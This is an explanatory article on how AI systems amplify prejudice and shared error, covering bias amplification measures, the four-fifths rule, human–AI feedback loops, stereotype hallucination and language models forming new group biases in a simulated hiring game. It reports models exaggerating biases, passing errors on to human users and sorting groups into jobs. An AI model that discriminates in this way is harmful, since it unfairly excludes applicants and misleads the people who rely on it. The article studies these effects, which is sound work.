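# How advanced AI could amplify prejudice, group bias and collective error in social institutions

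## What does it mean for AI to amplify prejudice or shared error?

Bias amplification occurs when a system's output is more biased than its input, or when a person becomes more biased after using the system. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI). In the 2010s, computer scientists found that programs trained on lopsided data sometimes make predictions that are more lopsided than the data. This finding now matters outside computer science because employers, courts and welfare offices use such programs to help judge people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring by AI, cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies reported using AI to recruit.

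Critics who say that AI "amplifies prejudice" can mean different harms. A hiring model might treat women worse than the recruiters it replaced did, or it might treat them exactly as those recruiters did, but at a thousand companies. Some of the harm has little to do with prejudice, because a model used in many places can be wrong about the same people in all of them.

### The vocabulary of prejudice

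A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share some trait, and people apply it to individual members. A manager who never offers mothers jobs that involve travel, assuming they want to stay near home, acts on a stereotype. The manager may like mothers and think the policy is kind. Prejudice is an unfavourable attitude towards people, or unfavourable treatment of them, because of their group. A lending officer who demands extra paperwork from everyone with a foreign surname treats those applicants with prejudice, whatever she believes about their finances.

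In-group bias means favouring people one counts as "us" over people one counts as "them". It doesn't require hostility. If a promotions panel gives graduates of its members' old university the benefit of the doubt, it harms the other candidates even if it has nothing against them. Chauvinism, which goes further, is the belief that one's own group (a nation, sex, religion or species) is superior and deserves precedence. It becomes official policy when an education ministry has the history syllabus teach that the nation is superior to its neighbours.

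A collective error is a false belief or wrong decision that many people or institutions share. Suppose a credit bureau confuses a solvent borrower with someone of the same name who has bad credit, and every bank in town buys its records from that bureau. Every bank will refuse the borrower, so applying to another one won't correct the mistake. This example involves no prejudice against a group, but a false belief about a group can also be a collective error.

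The word "bias" means less in technical work than in ordinary speech. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, count a model as biased if it predicts a particular answer at a disproportionate rate for members of a particular group. By this definition, a model that correctly predicts breast cancer more often for women than for men is biased. A measured bias is therefore a reason to look for prejudice, but does not establish it.

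### How a model picks up a bias

Many of these systems learn from labelled examples, where the label is the answer the model learns to reproduce. For a hiring model, an example might be a CV, and its label might record whether recruiters invited that person to an interview. Over a great many examples, the model guesses the label, and the training procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce it. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones, so if the recruiters marked women down, a model that marks women down will make fewer errors. The label is also often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. An interview invitation stands in for being good at the job, which nobody has measured.

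Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in vast collections of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune them by training them further on chosen examples and on ratings of their answers. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes how such models pick up old prejudices and stereotypes from their training text, for instance by associating men with professions and women with family. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that they can also absorb in-group bias from it. Fine-tuning can filter out openly offensive answers, but a slight change in the wording of a request may still bring out a hidden bias.

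Institutions use trained models in several ways. A caseworker may read a model's recommendation on a benefit claim before deciding. An employer may use a model to rank 2,000 applicants and read only the top 300 applications. A model may also act as an agent, carrying out whole tasks itself, such as reading applications, writing to candidates and booking interviews. These uses differ in who could catch a mistake. The caseworker sees every claim, but an agent can turn someone down without any person having opened the file.

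### Four meanings of "amplify"

A hypothetical example helps to separate four things that people often confuse. A company receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are, on average, equally qualified. Its recruiters invite 300 of the men and 260 of the women to interview, a gap of four percentage points. The company then trains a model on those decisions and uses it to choose whom to invite.

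The model may reproduce the bias without changing its size, inviting 300 men and 260 women and leaving women as a group no better or worse off than before.

Or it may enlarge the bias. It still issues 560 invitations, but 330 go to men and 230 to women, so the gap grows to ten points.

AI may also create a bias where none existed. The recruiters had invited people from the east and west sides of the city at the same rate, 280 out of 1,000 from each. Suppose the company keeps updating the model on how its recruits fare, and a few early recruits from the west side happen to quit. The model begins to give people from the west side lower scores, and now invites 310 from the east side and 250 from the west. This bias would be new, acquired from the model's experience in use rather than from its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

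The last possibility is that the bias stays the same size but reaches far more people. Fifty companies, each with the same number of applicants, adopt the model that reproduces the four-point gap, and women now receive 2,000 fewer invitations than men across all fifty. Previously each company had its own recruiters, some of whom favoured men, some women and some neither, so a woman who met prejudice at one company could try another. *Monocultural Biases* draws the same contrast for real labour markets, where discrimination used to vary a great deal between firms but wide use of language models could introduce the same biases everywhere.

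| What the model does | Invitations before | Invitations after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a bias | 300 men, 260 women | 300 men, 260 women | Gap stays at 4 points |
| Enlarges a bias | 300 men, 260 women | 330 men, 230 women | Gap grows from 4 to 10 points |
| Creates a bias | 280 east, 280 west | 310 east, 250 west | Gap grows from 0 to 6 points |
| Spreads a bias | 300 men, 260 women at one company | 300 men, 260 women at each of 50 companies | Gap stays at 4 points; shortfall grows from 40 to 2,000 invitations |

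In computer science the term usually covers only the enlarged bias. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) counts a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women as amplifying bias only if those rates differ from the rates in its training data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) introduced a widely used measure. For each pairing of a group with an outcome (men invited, men rejected, women invited, women rejected), the rate in the data is subtracted from the model's rate. The difference keeps its sign if the data already tilt that group towards that outcome, and its sign is reversed if they don't. The measure is the average of the results. For the enlarged bias above, the model invites 33% of men where the recruiters invited 30%, a difference of +0.03. It invites 23% of women where they invited 26%, a difference of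 −0.03, which becomes +0.03 because the data tilt women away from invitations. The two rejection pairings also come to +0.03, so the average is +0.03.

For the reproduced bias, the measure is zero. Hall and colleagues, who use it in their experiments, warn that zero means only that the model has not added to the bias in the data, not that its predictions are unbiased. A negative value means that the model has reduced the bias. The measure is also zero for the created bias between east and west, because the data contain no tilt to enlarge and the pluses and minuses cancel. It is zero for the spread bias too, at each of the fifty companies. A model can therefore score zero while causing any of three of the four harms.

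Models can exaggerate a bias in their training data even though training rewards them for matching the labels. Hall and colleagues studied this with small pictures of clothing and everyday objects, which they divided at random into a "positive" and a "negative" class. They then made two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. In one setting, they inverted 30% of the positive images and 70% of the negative ones. Inversion did not change what a picture showed, but a model could use it as a clue to the class. When the groups were perfectly balanced, there was no bias to amplify, and the models did not create any. At intermediate levels of bias, they consistently exaggerated the link between group and class.

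The effect appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the class was easier to recognise, the models reduced the bias early in training. The same effect could occur in hiring, where a name or a sports club may reveal an applicant's sex but hardly anything on a CV reveals ability directly. However, the experiment used inverted pictures, which are very different from job applications. It shows that ordinary training can amplify a bias, but not how often this happens in employers' systems. The frequency probably varies between systems. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) offers a mathematical account in which bias amplification depends on how design choices, such as the number of parameters, interact with features of the data, such as the imbalance between groups.

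### Where a bias enters

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorts biases by origin as preexisting, technical or emergent.

Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and it exists before anyone builds the system. GPT-3, an early large language model, often completed prompts about Muslims with violent or negative language. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* cites this finding as an example of prejudice that models learn from their training text.

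Technical bias arises from technical constraints and design decisions. For example, the smallest networks that Hall and colleagues trained amplified bias more than mid-sized ones, probably because they had too little capacity to learn what the objects looked like and relied on the easier clue of inversion. The largest networks also amplified bias more than mid-sized ones. The researchers guess that these networks had spare capacity and used group membership to make their predictions more confident.

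Emergent bias, in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, arises when a system is in use. It typically appears after the design is finished, when the users or conditions differ from those the designers planned for. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* mentions a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that worked only on images from certain hospitals. The model would harm patients elsewhere only once their hospitals adopted it.

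One system can have all three problems, and labeling them does not establish who is to blame. The X-ray model failed in new hospitals partly because of what its developers had put in the training data. The labels also do not resolve the wider dispute over whether such harm ultimately starts in technology or in culture and institutions.

Some newer papers use "emergent" differently from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who meant a mismatch between a finished system and the setting in which people use it. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of networks in which several AI models work together, cites a paper titled *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. In work of this kind, the word tends to mean bias that arises from the models' own behaviour or interactions. "Newly formed bias" is a safer name for a group bias that a model acquires from its own experience.

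### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a test for unequal outcomes that auditors of AI hiring tools also use. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a selection rate significantly below the highest group's.

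In the invented company, the recruiters selected 30% of men and 26% of women. The impact ratio for women is 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87, which is above the threshold. With the model that enlarged the bias, the ratio is 23 ÷ 33, or 0.70, which is below it.

The line is a rule of thumb. As the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces the law, describes the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The recruiters' gap might qualify, because with 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large a little less than one time in twenty. Conversely, an employer who picks two of ten men and one of ten women has a ratio of 0.5, but a single decision accounts for the entire difference. Agencies also look first at the "bottom line" of the whole selection process. If later interviews restore the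 balance, agencies will not usually examine an AI screening stage that fails the test by itself.

A ratio below the threshold does not prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer can defend a selection method by showing that it relates to the job. The test also has limits. It compares groups at one moment, so it cannot show whether a model has enlarged a bias or inherited it. It covers race, sex and ethnic group, so it would miss the bias against the west side unless the neighbourhoods also differed in ethnic make-up. It applies to one employer at a time, and each of the fifty companies with the same biased model would pass with a ratio of 0.87.

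The rule's legal basis is now in doubt. It serves the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that falls more harshly on one group, even without intent to discriminate. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which had to choose between using promotion results that favoured white candidates and discarding those results because of race. The Office reads the law as covering only practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

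Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the doctrine rightly focuses on whether a screening device measures what the job requires. In her view, AI makes this focus more important, because AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A company can, without intending to discriminate, buy a model that has learned a prejudice from its training data, and a test that looks for signs of intent could easily miss it.

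The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims (law firm Crowell, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). But federal agencies have begun to act on the administration's position. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC took down from its website *Title VII and AI* (2023), a document on how to assess AI hiring tools for adverse impact. The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026. By August the EEOC had proposed rescinding the guidelines altogether, but the experts consulted for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) were advising employers to keep running adverse-impact analyses.

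## How can a small human bias grow when people and AI learn from each other?

The invented company's hiring model learned from recruiters, but recruiters can also learn from a model. If they see every day which applicants it ranks highly, their idea of a good applicant may shift, and their later decisions may train the next model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the people or data that later shape the system. A bias can grow in such a loop if the model exaggerates the bias in the data it learns from and people then pick up the model's bias.

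*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested both steps in a series of experiments with 1,401 people.

### From 53% to 61% in three stages

The main experiment used a task with no social content. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so each set had a correct answer. Half of the sets were more sad, but people judged 53% of all the sets to be more sad. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the task, when the figure was almost 57%. It then fell to about 52%, which suggests people were correcting themselves.

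The researchers next used these 5,000 answers as labels to train a kind of neural network common in image recognition. They tested it on 300 new sets of faces, again half sad and half happy, and it classified 65% of them as more sad. When the researchers trained it on the right answers instead, it classified 96% of new sets correctly and showed almost no bias, so the task was not too hard for the network.

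In the last stage, 50 new people did the task alone for 150 trials and called 49.9% of the sets more sad. They then worked with the network for 300 trials. In each trial they answered, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time.

More importantly, the answers people gave before seeing the network's also became more biased. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks of trials to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3% overall. People had therefore learned to judge new faces more as the network did, rather than simply deferring to it, and they ended up more biased than the people whose answers had trained it.

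### Why noisy labels enlarge a bias

The jump from 53% to 65% can happen because a network that matches as many individual answers as possible may not match their overall proportions.

The extreme case makes this clear. Suppose the labels are random, so that 53% are "sad" whatever the faces look like, and suppose a classifier answers "sad" for a share *s* of the sets. Each "sad" answer matches its label with probability 0.53, and each "happy" answer with probability 0.47. The expected share of matches is

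0.53*s* + 0.47(1 − *s*) = 0.47 + 0.06*s*

This grows with *s*, so the classifier with the fewest errors has *s* = 1. It always answers "sad" and matches 53% of the labels, whereas a classifier that copied the proportions in the labels, with *s* = 0.53, would match only 50.2%. Minimizing errors therefore turns a three-point lean in the labels into a fifty-point bias in the output. The same holds for any lean. If a share *q* of the labels are "sad", the share of matches is (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*s*, which is highest at *s* = 1 whenever *q* is above one half.

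Accurate labels remove the incentive. Suppose all the labels are correct until someone switches 3% of them from "happy" to "sad". Again 53% of the labels are "sad", but now the faces almost completely determine the label. Only 6% of the happy sets are mislabeled, so "happy" remains the better guess for all of them. An ideal learner would ignore the switched labels and show no bias.

Glickman and Sharot trained their network on both kinds of label. Bias here means the percentage of "sad" answers above the correct 50%.

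| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Right answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| People's answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3% | 50% |

With random labels, the network called every set sad, just as the derivation predicts. With nearly clean labels, it did slightly worse than an ideal learner would, keeping the 3% bias but not enlarging it.

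People's answers lie between these extremes, and an invented example shows how they could produce a figure like 65%. Imagine 100 sets of faces: 35 clearly sad, 35 clearly happy and 30 hard to call. People answer "sad" for 90% of the clearly sad sets, 10% of the clearly happy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 53 sets in all. A classifier that always picks the most likely answer will call all the clearly sad sets and all the hard ones sad, and none of the clearly happy ones, for a total of 65. The total is higher because people split their answers on the hard sets, while the classifier gives the same answer every time.

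Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a more general version for one standard type of data. The less information the inputs give about the answer, the more the most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the more common answer, and any correction makes it less accurate. They also found a kind of amplification that developers can avoid. With too little training data, a common training method gives too much weight to many weak clues. If most of these clues point towards one answer, the model over-predicts that answer even when the two answers are equally common. Removing some of the weak clues reduced the bias without making the models less accurate.

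The same arithmetic has distorted a widely used voter database. US political campaigns often guess voters' race from their names and addresses. If a hundred voters each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, about forty of them are Black, but software that picks the most likely label will count none of them as Black. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examined a commercial voter file that labels people in essentially this way. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, the file's share of African-American voters was 28.2% too low. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this and the labelling rule for the other 11.9.

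The rule favours whichever group is largest. It over-represents Asian voters in Hawaii and African-American voters in Washington, DC. Dong and colleagues proved that the distortion can occur even when the probabilities are correct, and that it disappears only if the model can identify everyone perfectly. However, they could remove it with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing all the labels together so that the totals matched the probabilities.

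Researchers had noticed this kind of amplification years earlier in programs that label or describe photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reported that about two thirds of the object names in one image collection became more strongly tied to one sex after training, and that the objects with the most lopsided data tended to shift the most. *Women also Snowboard* (2018) found that captioning models also exaggerated gender bias. Some of the noise in the training data came from caption writers, who might call a snowboarder a man when the picture didn't show the person's sex.

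Hiring data are probably noisy as well, since two recruiters can easily disagree about the same CV. If sex were the only predictor of an invitation at the invented company, a model would score every man at 0.30 and every woman at 0.26, the rates at which recruiters had invited them. An employer who invited the 560 highest scorers would then invite only men. Real applications contain other information, so the result should be less extreme. But the less this information predicts recruiters' decisions, the more a small difference between groups will determine the ranking.

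### Whether people amplify bias in each other

Glickman and Sharot found no reliable growth in the bias when people learned from other people instead of from AI. They repeated the face experiment with human participants in place of the network. These participants saw 100 sets of faces along with the answers of people from the first stage, then judged ten new sets themselves. They called 54.8% of the sets more sad, which is not reliably different from the original 53%. When 50 new people worked with these human answers, their own "more sad" answers rose from 50.6% to 51.5%, a change that could easily be chance.

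The difference between the two chains has at least two possible causes. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, and people may also respect an AI's answer more than a stranger's. The researchers separated these causes by swapping the labels, so that some people saw the network's answers but believed they came from another person, while others saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Analysts can also use this method to tell technical causes of bias from social ones.

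| Source of the answers | What people were told | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The label strongly affected whether people changed their answers in a disagreement. They switched about twice as often when they thought the network's answers came from an AI rather than a person, and almost three times as often when they thought the human answers did. The label had a smaller effect on what they learned. The AI's answers produced more bias overall than the human ones, and the label mainly made the bias grow faster from block to block.

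Glickman and Sharot note that people may be rational to learn from an AI they believe is better at a task. An AI's answers also tend to be less erratic than a person's, so people can more easily pick up patterns in them, including wrong ones.

The human chain is limited evidence because the people in its middle stage judged only ten new sets each and, unlike the network, had a lifetime's experience of reading faces. The comparison suggests that this network passed on more bias than people did in the same position, but it doesn't establish that groups of people never exaggerate one another's prejudices.

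### Accurate advice spreads too

People also learn from an accurate AI. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were going from left to right. Each person did 30 trials with each of three simple programs. One program was always correct, one overestimated the percentage by an average of 25 points, and one made random errors of the same average size. People gave their own estimate before they saw the program's, so they could not copy it.

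With the biased program, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate program, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The program with random errors did not make them reliably more biased or more accurate than they had been alone. In longer follow-up experiments with 50 people each, the biased program produced a bias of about 5 points, and the accurate program reduced errors by about 3.6 points.

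Participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. This is a problem for any institution that relies on staff to notice when a tool is biasing their judgment.

### From sad faces to stereotypes

Errors about faces and dots are not prejudices, so Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, using Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, fewer than half of financial managers are men of any race.

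In the experiment, 100 participants saw six faces on each trial, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The share of their choices that went to the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group, which looked at abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave the same result.

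This shows that biased pictures can strengthen a stereotype, at least for a few minutes. However, participants had just seen many pictures of people presented as financial managers and may have treated them as evidence about the profession. Guessing which of several strangers is most likely to be a financial manager also differs from deciding whether to hire someone.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 782 people, that studied gender stereotypes more directly. Participants looked at 24 faces of young white men and women and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impressions. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait was associated with men or women, so the researchers could measure how far participants' choices followed stereotypes. Before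 they received any advice, participants in every experiment chose more male-typical traits for men and more female-typical ones for women.

They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Stereotyping increased among participants whose recommendations always matched the stereotype. For those whose recommendations always went against it, the original bias reversed, and they chose more male-typical traits for women than for men.

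Stereotypical advice influenced participants more than advice that challenged stereotypes. In the second experiment, the bias in participants' choices was 0.46 times the bias in the advice when the advice was stereotypical, and 0.29 times when it challenged stereotypes. Part of this gap arose because participants already leaned towards stereotypes, so the challenging advice first had to cancel that lean. Participants accepted counter-stereotypical advice about women's faces as readily as stereotypical advice, but they were less willing to assign female-typical traits to men's faces.

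When the advice came as a short written description instead of highlighted words, the gap narrowed to 0.51 versus 0.45, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5, an older language model, wrote these descriptions around traits the researchers had chosen. In this experiment, neutral descriptions removed participants' bias altogether. They did not do so in the last experiment, where the model could reword the traits and participants followed its neutral suggestions less often.

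Allan and colleagues measured people's choices while the advice was on the screen, so their results show that people follow stereotypical advice, but not that they learn from it. A recruiter looking at a biased ranking might follow it in the same way. Glickman and Sharot's evidence of learning comes from the judgements people made before they saw the AI's answer.

Language models can also introduce exaggerated stereotypes into a feedback loop without anyone deliberately putting them there. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people inkblots and abstract art, which have no agreed meaning. Three hundred people wrote down the objects, ideas and feelings that the pictures brought to mind. Other participants predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would write. Two language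 models, GPT-4o mini and a small version of Llama, did both tasks. For the first task, they were asked to respond as a member of each group.

To measure how different the groups appeared, the researchers gave each list of words to a language model and asked which of two groups it came from. If the groups did not differ, the model should be right about half the time. GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time when Republicans and Democrats described the pictures for themselves, 65% of the time for people's predictions about the two parties, and 90% of the time for its own predictions. The pattern was broadly the same for men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people.

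People had exaggerated slight differences, but the models' predictions bore little relation to what anyone had written, including what the models themselves wrote when they played a group member. The researchers call this "stereotype hallucination". A company that asked such a model how women or country people would react to an advertisement might get a confident account of a difference that does not exist.

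The study tested only two small models that are now well behind the best. The same two models served as judges, and they may recognise machine-made stereotypes more easily than human ones. The researchers also told the human participants, falsely, that science had found differences between the groups, so people might exaggerate less without that prompt. Still, the result fits with other work. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o judged people's competence from their faces with a larger bias than human participants, although it was instructed to rely on instinct when unsure.

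### From the laboratory to institutions

None of these experiments took place in a workplace. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For Glickman and Sharot's participants, *d* was 0.84 in the face task, 0.46 in the financial-manager task and 0.28 in the main dots task. The effect was largest in the most artificial task, in which people made hundreds of quick judgements about ambiguous pictures and saw an AI's answer after each one.

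A benefits officer has more information and time, and has to answer for mistakes. But an officer may use the same tool for years and get little feedback that could reveal a biased tool, just as an employer may never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

The experiment with faces also stopped after bias had passed from people to AI and back once. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had worked with the first, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is a reasonable prediction, not something they observed. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* extends the idea to healthcare. If a system's outputs influence who receives treatment, and treatment records then train the next version, an early disparity can pass from one version to the next. This argument about how institutions could behave rests on the laboratory findings, not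 on new data from hospitals.

In several of the studies, the "AI" was also simulated. The programs in the dots task followed fixed rules, and Allan and colleagues chose the recommended traits in advance. This let researchers control the bias precisely, but it means the advice was often more consistently biased than a real product's would be.

Advice from a real AI system doesn't always make human bias worse. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. The doctors were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman act the part from the same script. They answered four questions about the patient's care, then could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to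 80% for the Black woman, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

This result is consistent with the laboratory work. The researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions for this case did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the doctors had no such bias to pick up from it. They improved, as people did with the accurate program in the dots task. But the study tested only one case, and the doctors knew that a researcher was watching.

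Glickman and Sharot replicated several of their own findings, including the network's amplification of bias, which they reproduced with a different network design. No independent team seems to have replicated the whole chain from people to AI and back to people. The second half, in which people take on an AI's error, has better support.

Much of that support comes from a Spanish research group. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people kept making a simulated AI's characteristic mistake after it stopped helping them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by checking whether most cells were dark or light. The AI gave correct advice on every type of sample except one, which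 it always got wrong. The researchers switched the AI off after 60 trials.

Participants kept making mistakes after the AI's advice stopped, though sometimes fewer. In the first experiment, the error rate on the critical samples among people who had received no warning about the AI was 29% with its advice and 19% without it. In the second experiment, where the AI had wrongly reported disease, the error rate among unwarned people fell only from 35% with its advice to 31% afterwards. These lasting errors are more striking because the participants knew the correct rule and had practised it. A prejudice about job applicants might be harder to correct, because no simple rule can expose it.

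All of these tests took place within a single session, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the resulting bias would last. The closest evidence on longer periods comes from research on persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations still affected people's moral judgements 14 to 16 days later, among the 47 participants who returned. But a chatbot that argues for a position is different from a tool that repeats an error, and the two effects may not last equally long.

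Evidence from medicine suggests that people can learn both good and bad lessons from the same tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error when they later worked alone. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right. A hospital that measured only their overall accuracy could miss the error they had learned.

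Warnings help somewhat. Vicente and Matute told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While assisted by the AI, these participants got 13% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 29% for participants who were told nothing. In the next experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased also reduced errors. Neither message reliably stopped people from applying the AI's mistake to new, ambiguous samples. In the final experiment, people who read the warning and then used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

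## Can AI form group prejudices that nobody taught it?

In the experiments on faces and stereotypes, there had to be an existing bias to amplify. But the invented company's model became biased against people from the west side of the city only because a few early recruits from there happened to quit. A system can form such a bias without any prejudice in its training data if it learns from the results of its own choices and stops trying options too early when they start badly.

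### How one failure can exclude a group

Suppose a manager hires doctors from two groups she knows nothing about, the Tufa and the Aima. Each hire fills a post and gives her some information about that doctor's group. She can hire from the group that has done better so far, which researchers call exploitation, or try the other group to learn more about it, which they call exploration. She may miss out on a good doctor today by exploring, but if she never explores, she can't discover that her opinion of a group is wrong.

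In each group, 90% of candidates would succeed, but she doesn't know this. She hires one candidate from each group, and after that always hires from the group with the higher success rate so far.

| Round | Hired | Result | Tufa successes | Aima successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tufa | Success | 1 of 1 | None tried |
| 2 | Aima | Failure | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | Tufa | Success | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
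| 4 | Tufa | Failure | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | Tufa | Success | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

The Aima success rate is now zero, and only another Aima hire could raise it. The Tufa rate will drop whenever a Tufa doctor fails, but after one success it can never reach zero, so the manager will never hire an Aima doctor again. About 18% of managers who follow this rule will permanently exclude one of two equally good groups after their first two hires, because the chance that exactly one of those hires fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

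Her rule corrects her opinion of a group only when that opinion is too high. If she overrates the Tufa, she will keep hiring them and see some of them fail, but if she underrates the Aima, she will stop hiring them and learn nothing more about them. A group can also be passed over without any of its members failing, since a manager whose first Tufa doctor does well may see no reason to try anyone else.

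### The hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models form group prejudices that nobody taught them, using a game psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills 40 posts, one at a time. Each post has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks one, learns whether that person suited the job and earns a point if so. The player is told to make as many good hires as possible.

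The jobs come in four types, based on how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Doctors count as warm and competent, lawyers as competent but less warm, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as neither. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success at every job. Each model played 30 games with each style of prompt.

The researchers measured the outcome with a stratification index, which captures how far each group ends up in its own type of job. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *p* is the share of a group's hires that fall in one job type, the group's entropy is

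*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the four job types. Entropy is 2 bits if the group's hires are spread evenly over all four types, and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over games. It therefore runs from 0, when every group does every type of job equally often, to 2 bits, when each group does only one. If every group worked in just two types of job, in equal numbers, the index would be 1.

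Even a fair lottery scores about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group rarely spread perfectly over four job types.

| Who chose the applicants | Stratification index (bits) |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

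If a group has one main type of job and its other hires are spread evenly over the remaining three, the human score corresponds to about 76% of its hires being in the main type. The average leading model's score corresponds to about 90%, and o3's to 98%.

The result did not depend on the hiring story or the points. Wu and colleagues also asked models to place refugees in Canadian cities and conscripts in military branches, without any points. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts.

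### Evidence that the bias was new

If a model associated the word "Tufa" with doctors before the game began, the Tufa should become doctors in game after game. If the bias instead grows out of lucky and unlucky hires, the Tufa might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next. The researchers therefore compared each group's jobs across games, using a measure that is 0 if the pattern never changes and 1 if the patterns never overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the patterns varied a good deal.

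For comparison, the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o, answering directly, again stratified heavily, with an index of 1.52, but its variation between games was only 0.14. It was mostly repeating stereotypes it had learned in training.

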